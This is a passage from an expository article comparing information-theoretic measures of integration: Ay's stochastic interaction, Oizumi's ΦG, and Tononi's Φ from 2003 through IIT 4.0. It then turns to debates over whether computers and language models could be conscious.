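where the sum runs over the values of W. Their measure, causal information integration, is the divergence of the nearest kernel of this form from the real one. The fresh coin is such a hidden variable, so that example scores 0. The measure also respects the mutual-information bound if W has enough possible values, since W can then produce any correlation among the next states. It is never lower than Oizumi's ΦG, because every kernel of this form also belongs to Oizumi's set. An iterative method, the em-algorithm, searches for the nearest kernel.

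For the four pairs in the table, causal information integration equals Oizumi's ΦG. Both measures give 1 bit for the swap, because a shared coin toss that determines whether both bits keep their values or both flip is a legitimate hidden variable. Including the hidden variable makes it clearer what the measure attributes to outside influences, but it can still attribute too much to them. Someone who knows that a system has no outside influences has a good reason to prefer stochastic interaction.

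### Tests on simulated networks

Kanwal and colleagues simulated Boltzmann machines with five two-state nodes, each receiving weighted connections from all the nodes. A parameter β controls how closely the nodes follow their inputs, from pure noise at zero to almost deterministic behaviour at high values. The researchers averaged the results over 100 random sets of weights between 0 and 1. As β increased, stochastic interaction and ΦG both rose and then fell, which fits the intuition that complexity lies between randomness and order. Multi-information kept rising, and whole-minus-sum Φ became negative. Mutual information stayed above both stochastic interaction and ΦG.

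Results varied more among networks with both positive and negative weights. In one, stochastic interaction kept rising with β while ΦG fell towards zero. In another, both measures levelled off above zero, which Kanwal and colleagues consider reasonable, since a deterministic network can still go through a rich cycle of states. Stochastic interaction also often exceeded the mutual information. The nodes share no noise, so the excess must come from double counting.

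They then used stochastic interaction to study learning, because its closed form makes it easier to analyse than ΦG. They tested nine-node Hopfield networks, which store patterns by adjusting their connections. When all nodes updated at the same time, stochastic interaction rose on average as the networks stored more random patterns, but it showed no clear trend when nodes updated separately.

Mediano and colleagues tested six measures on linear Gaussian networks, including causal density and integrated synergy (information about the future that the parts provide only jointly). Their smallest network has two units. Each unit's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus noise with variance 1. The experiment varies the correlation between the two noise terms. The Gaussian formula from the previous section, together with the decomposition, shows what happens:

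| Noise correlation | I(X; X′) | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Transfer entropies, added up | Dependence among next states given X | Stochastic interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.737 | 0.124 | 0.305 | 0 | 0.305 |
| 0.9 | 0.737 | −0.645 | 0.045 | 1.198 | 1.243 |
| 0.99 | 0.737 | −0.728 | 0.005 | 2.826 | 2.830 |

As the noise correlation approaches 1, stochastic interaction goes to infinity, even though the transfer entropies vanish. This is the clearest case against using it on data with strong shared noise. ΦG doesn't change in this network, while Φ*, integrated synergy and causal density fall to zero. Mediano and colleagues think zero is the right limit, because the two units become copies of each other. By that standard ΦG fails too, although one could reply that the connections are as strong as before and only the noise has changed.

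They also studied networks of eight units, taking the lowest value over divisions into two groups of four, without normalisation. This keeps the comparison fair, but their version of Φ̃ differs slightly from the original. In a network optimised for high whole-minus-sum Φ, stochastic interaction again diverged as the noise correlation increased. ΦG now rose slightly, and Φ* and causal density fell less steeply than in the two-unit network.

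*Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) compared six architectures with uncorrelated noise and the same overall coupling strength. Four of the six measures ranked a one-way ring highest. Stochastic interaction and causal density ranked all six architectures in the same order, with an optimised weighted network first and the ring second. Their agreement makes sense because, without shared noise, stochastic interaction consists entirely of transfer entropy. All the measures ranked the fully connected network last. The rankings can change with coupling strength. According to the paper's preprint, the optimised networks scored higher than the ring on whole-minus-sum Φ when the coupling was weaker.

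Mediano and colleagues favour Φ*, integrated synergy and causal density, which also peaked at intermediate levels of correlation in random networks. But the results depend on linear Gaussian dynamics, and no two measures agreed in every analysis.

Their summary of mathematical properties wrongly lists Φ̃ as sensitive to the units of measurement, on the grounds that rescaling a continuous variable changes its entropy. Changing one signal from volts to millivolts adds the same amount to that signal's conditional entropy and to the conditional entropy of the whole, so the two additions cancel. The identity also implies this, since rescaling affects neither whole-minus-sum Φ nor multi-information. Units can matter only if one normalises by entropy when choosing the partition, because rescaling may then change the choice.

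### Brain recordings

Oizumi and colleagues (2016) also checked whether the violations occur in real data. They used recordings from an awake macaque with 128 electrodes on the surface of its brain, combined neighbouring electrodes into 64 signals, and treated each signal as a separate part. They approximated the signals as Gaussian and varied the delay between the present and next states from 1 to 500 milliseconds.

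Mutual information fell steadily as the delay increased. Φ* stayed positive and below the mutual information, peaking at a delay of about 20 milliseconds. Whole-minus-sum Φ was negative at short delays. Stochastic interaction remained large even as the mutual information approached zero, so at long delays it mostly measured correlation between signals at the same moment. This problem did not appear in Barrett and Seth's earlier simulations because they used only uncorrelated noise.

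The experiment shows that the choice of measure matters for brain data, but the monkey was awake throughout, so the results could not show that Φ* tracks consciousness. A measure can also obey the bound without approximating Φ. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Integrated information theory* that researchers have so far computed only proxies for IIT's quantities and have not calculated Φ itself for any real physical system.

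## Tononi's Φ and the debate over conscious machines

Stochastic interaction can include the effects of shared input and miss influences that correlation hides. Tononi's group avoided both problems by defining Φ in terms of an intervention, which means setting the state of the parts from outside and observing what follows. The difference from Ay's approach was small at first, but it led to a quite different kind of measure in later versions of the theory.

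### Effective information

Tononi's standard illustration is a digital camera. A sensor with a million photodiodes, each on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states. But the photodiodes do not affect one another, so the camera would work just as well if someone cut the chip into a million pieces.

To tell such a collection from an integrated system, Tononi and Sporns (2003), in *Measuring information integration*, used a quantity called effective information. One divides the system into two parts, A and B, replaces A's outputs with random noise in which every pattern is equally likely, and measures how much of that noise shows up in B:

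EI(A → B) = I(A; B), with A's outputs replaced by noise

The noise injected into A can't depend on B, so any information that B shares with it must come from A's effect on B. That effect may be direct or may pass through units outside both parts. One then injects noise into B, measures A's response, and adds the two results.

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, defines Φ as this sum across the minimum information partition. The search for that partition considers only divisions into two parts and compares them after normalising by the capacity of the smaller part.

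If two bits swap values at each step but are always equal, their stochastic interaction is 0. Injecting noise into either bit breaks the correlation and reveals 1 bit of influence in each direction, so Φ as defined in 2003 is 2 bits. If the same fresh coin toss sets both bits at each step, noise in either has no effect on the other, so Φ is 0, although the stochastic interaction is 1 bit.

Tononi also changed what the measure applies to. He calculates Φ for every subset of units and keeps the "complexes", which are subsets with positive Φ that do not lie inside a larger subset with higher Φ. Adding an isolated bit to a thousand-unit system reduces Φ for the whole system to zero, but the thousand units still form a complex that excludes the bit.

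### The 2008 version

The 2003 measure gives a system one value for its overall capacity to integrate information. But experience changes from moment to moment, so David Balduzzi and Tononi redefined Φ for individual states in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*. Their version measures how much information a system's current state gives about its previous state, beyond what the parts give separately.

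One of their examples has three bits, each of which becomes 1 exactly when the other two were both 1. Before the new state is known, all eight earlier states count as equally likely. If the new state is 001, the earlier one must have been 110, so the system has generated 3 bits of information. If the new state is 000, four earlier states are possible, so the system has generated only 1 bit.

One then repeats the calculation for each part, treating input from the other parts as noise. The 2008 Φ is the divergence between the two answers:

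Φ(x′) = D( P(X | x′) ‖ P(X₁ | x₁′) × … × P(X_m | x_m′) )

taken across the minimum information partition. The value can vary a lot over time. In a noisy network of eight units that Balduzzi and Tononi optimised for high Φ, it ranged from 0.25 to 2.9 bits during 800 steps.

For a fixed partition, averaging over the states that the system enters gives

average Φ = Σ H(Xᵢ | Xᵢ′) − H(X | X′)

This is the formula for stochastic interaction with X and X′ exchanged. The 2008 Φ therefore differs from Ay's measure in four ways: it looks backward in time, assumes that all earlier states are equally likely, has a value for each state, and uses the minimum information partition. Balduzzi and Tononi call stochastic interaction "a related measure". They say that their approach compares the whole with its parts, whereas stochastic interaction compares the parts with one another. This difference is hard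 to see in the formulas, since both subtract the uncertainty of the whole from the summed uncertainties of the parts.

These choices change the result for the XOR pair, in which both bits become 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. When all present states are equally likely and the pair is split into single bits, stochastic interaction is 2 bits. In the backward calculation, each bit's next value gives no information about its own present value, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for each. The pair as a whole also has 1 bit of uncertainty, because 00 could have come from 00 or 11, and 11 from 01 or 10. The backward value is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. In the long run, the pair settles at 00, so the value is 0 in both directions.

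Stochastic interaction and whole-minus-sum Φ differ by a multi-information term, which accounts for the gap between 2 bits and 1. When the calculation runs backward, from X′ to X, this term is the multi-information of X, which is zero when all present states are equally likely. In that case, the averaged 2008 Φ equals whole-minus-sum Φ, so it can't exceed I(X; X′). It also can't be negative, because it is an average of divergences. It therefore satisfies both limits that Oizumi and colleagues later proposed. Those limits came into conflict only with Barrett and Seth's versions for recorded data.

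More strangely, the assumption also gives the XOR pair a 2008 Φ of 1 bit at every step while it rests at 00, because 00 still rules out two of the four possible earlier states. Its stochastic interaction during that time is 0. Tononi's group accepts this kind of result. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* that silent neurons contribute to consciousness if they could fire, but not if they are unable to.

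### In what sense Ay's measure is a precursor

Ay's preprint appeared in December 2001, seven years after *A measure for brain complexity* and before Tononi and Sporns published their definition of Φ in 2003. Ay says the two lines of research reached closely related concepts independently, and he takes this as a sign that the concepts are natural. Amari and colleagues also say that Ay derived his measure independently, but they match it with the measure Barrett and Seth proposed in 2011, which is closer to it than any version of Φ from Tononi's group.

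Stochastic interaction is thus a precursor of Φ in that it came earlier and belongs to the same mathematical family. Neither account suggests that Tononi and Sporns built on it, though by 2008 Balduzzi and Tononi had cited a paper by Ay and Wennekers. The family also predates Ay's measure, which extends the multi-information of the 1994 paper.

### From statistics to mechanisms

The next two versions of the theory moved much further from Ay's measure. IIT 3.0 (2014) evaluates what the current state of each subset of units specifies about the system's possible past and future. The results form a cause-effect structure, which the theory identifies with the experience. To compare distributions, IIT 3.0 replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between states, where work is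 the amount moved times the distance.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) changed the measure again. A system in its current state specifies one particular effect state. Let p be the probability that the intact system gives to this state, and p_cut its probability after someone cuts some of the connections. The integrated effect information for the cut is

φₑ = p log₂ (p / p_cut)

or zero if the cut makes the effect state more likely. Suppose two bits swap values and are now in state 10. The effect state is 01, with probability 1. Cutting the connection into the first bit makes its next value random, so the probability of 01 falls to ½ and φₑ is 1 bit.

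A similar formula gives the integrated cause information, and the smaller of the two is the value for that cut. The system's integrated information, φs, is the value at the minimum partition. A complex is now a set of units with a higher φs than any set that overlaps it. IIT 4.0 defines Φ separately, as the sum of the contributions of all the causes and effects inside the complex and of the relations among them.

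The cuts are directional. *System Integrated Information* (2023) explains that a cut can remove a part's inputs, its outputs or both, because every part must both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it. This reverses how the theory treats systems in which influence runs only one way. The last row of the table describes such a system, in which the first bit is a fresh coin toss at every step and the second copies the first.

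| Two bits | Stochastic interaction, all present states equally likely | 2003 Φ | 2008 Φ, averaged | φs of IIT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap values | 2 | 2 | 2 | above 0 |
| Both follow one fresh coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-way copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In 2008, Balduzzi and Tononi found that feedforward networks could achieve high Φ, but only inefficiently. In IIT 4.0, a purely feedforward network has a φs of zero, whatever its size.

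The newer quantities also can't be determined from a system's activity. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies objections to machine consciousness, gives an example with three systems of three binary units each. The systems are wired differently, but all three start by going from 000 to 100 to 010. One is reducible, with a φs of 0, and splits into two smaller complexes. Recordings of only these steps would be identical, so no statistic calculated from them could tell the systems apart.

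Marshall and colleagues say that researchers cannot reliably test IIT with whole-minus-sum Φ, Φ* or ΦG, because nobody has systematically checked these measures against φs. The same must apply to stochastic interaction. Such measures may still be useful in the search for signs of integrated information in the brain, which *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) calls "weak" IIT. Verdicts on whether machines are conscious come from "strong" IIT, which identifies an experience with a cause-effect structure.

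### A computer that simulates four units

IIT has never required a biological brain for consciousness. Tononi wrote in 2004 that it should be possible to build conscious artifacts, and *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense. According to IIT, however, running the right program is not enough to make a machine conscious.

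The 2008 paper already contained the core of this objection. Suppose a unit fires exactly when all eight of its inputs are active. Treated as a single component, it gives the system a Φ of 8 bits when it fires. But if the unit consists of two-input AND gates, the signals pass through a bottleneck, and Φ is 1 bit however many inputs there are. The function is the same, so Φ depends on how the hardware implements it.

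In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to a complete computer. They designed a simple stored-program computer with 117 binary units to simulate a target system of four binary units. The computer includes a clock, data registers and a program that encodes the target's transition table. It needs eight updates to calculate each step of the target, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

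The researchers applied the measures of IIT 4.0 to the individual logic units of both systems. The four-unit target is a single complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of 0 and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. The researchers then gave the computer a different target, which follows a cellular automaton rule. The new target's cause-effect structure was very different from the old one's, but the computer's remained simple and changed little.

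IIT allows units larger than single logic gates and picks the level at which φs is highest, so one might object that gates are the wrong level for describing the computer, just as single molecules would be for a brain. Marshall and colleagues report that grouping the gates into larger units does not reproduce the target's structure either, partly because the architecture has bottlenecks and partly because the units that IIT would accept do not correspond to the functions the computer performs.

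Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate human behaviour, perhaps even by simulating the neurons of a brain, without having our experience. Their calculation covers one small computer. They extend the conclusion to larger ones by arguing that the same bottlenecks persist at any size, which is plausible for machines that fetch and execute instructions in this way. The argument is less informative about other hardware, and Marshall and colleagues leave open whether quantum computers or neuromorphic chips, which imitate the parallel organisation of nervous systems, could support a large complex. They propose to study such systems next, though neuromorphic chips' lack of bottlenecks, which makes them interesting, also makes φs much harder to calculate.

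Intelligence and consciousness seem to occur together in animals, even if one can exist without the other. To explain why, Albantakis points to simulations in which small artificial agents evolved under biological constraints. The agents' integrated information increased over the generations when their environment was complex enough. Computer engineers do not work under the same constraints.

### The functionalist reply

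Findlay and colleagues present their result as a challenge to computational functionalism, the thesis that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls this probably the dominant view among computer scientists, and warns against confusing it with functionalism in general, since some functionalist theories are not purely computational. The main alternative in debates about AI is biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness requires a living body. According to *Consciousness and AI* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, IIT fits neither view, because the properties it relies on are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

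A computational functionalist can accept all the calculated values in the study by Findlay and colleagues. The computer and its target perform the same computation, so if computation determines consciousness, the study shows only that φs measures something else.

The most influential work on AI consciousness assumes computational functionalism. In a report also titled *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) use the best-supported neuroscientific theories to compile a list of indicators for assessing AI systems. They draw on global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They also use recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to feedback, but Albantakis points out that this requires treating feedback as a feature of an algorithm and not of physical wiring.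 A later version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2026), appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, with the philosophers David Chalmers and Tim Bayne among the additional authors.

The indicator method therefore offers a way to make progress for people who already reject IIT's central claim or are willing to set it aside, but it doesn't refute IIT. Albantakis objects that the indicators are too vague to settle hard cases. A network with two peripheral neurons and a small recurrent core arguably meets the functional criteria for a global workspace, yet supporters of global workspace theory generally resist calling anything so simple conscious. IIT is much more precise, but that isn't evidence that it measures the right thing.

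*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) responds to Findlay and colleagues more directly, by giving functionalism a mathematical structure of its own. It takes all the states that a system can reach and merges those that are functionally equivalent:

Can(S) = R_S / ∼_S

Here R_S is the set of reachable states and ∼_S is the equivalence relation on them. Any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same structure in this sense. A computer would therefore match the system it simulates, if the computer's eight updates count as a single step. But a giant lookup table with the same behaviour would match too, and many people find it hard to believe that a lookup table could be conscious.

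Another argument against IIT, the unfolding argument, does not assume functionalism. In principle, one can replace a recurrent network with a feedforward one that gives the same responses to the same inputs. According to IIT, the recurrent network may be conscious but the feedforward one is not. Yet both would give the same answers in any experiment, including the same reports about their experience, so it seems that no experiment could support this distinction.

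Albantakis replies that the argument leaves out first-person experience. Healthy adults can check their reports against what they actually experience, so researchers can test a theory on humans before applying it to machines. This is reasonable, since every theory of consciousness has to start from people who know that they are conscious. But it doesn't show how to confirm IIT's conclusion about a machine whose reports are just like ours. Support for that conclusion would have to come from how well IIT explains human experience compared with rival theories.

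### Measurements on language models and other networks

A modern language model has far too many states and partitions for its φs to be calculated. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a simpler quantity from IIT 4.0, intrinsic information, which compares the probability of a cause or effect state given the current state with its average probability over all possible starting states. The researchers calculated it for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model produced, and used the result as a reward to train the model. Adding the values for cause and effect worked better in training than the alternative, although IIT 4.0 uses the smaller of the two to calculate φs.

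The study does not claim that a high score makes a model conscious, for two good reasons. First, intrinsic information involves no partition, so it can be high even for a collection of parts that do not interact. Second, tokens belong to the software, but according to IIT the relevant causes and effects are those of the chips, which would break up into small complexes whatever program they were running.

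Another study, *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network* (2026), applies IIT 3.0 to a network of simplified neurons that add up their inputs and fire when the total passes a threshold. This study, the one on language models, and Findlay and colleagues all use IIT's quantities rather than stochastic interaction.

Ay's measure would be easier to calculate on a neural network, but it would measure something different. Suppose each layer of a feedforward network is treated as a part, and the network receives a stream of unrelated inputs. Every layer after the first takes its next state from the layer before it, so its own present state is a poor predictor of its next one. The stochastic interaction would be positive and could be large, while φs for the same layers would be zero.
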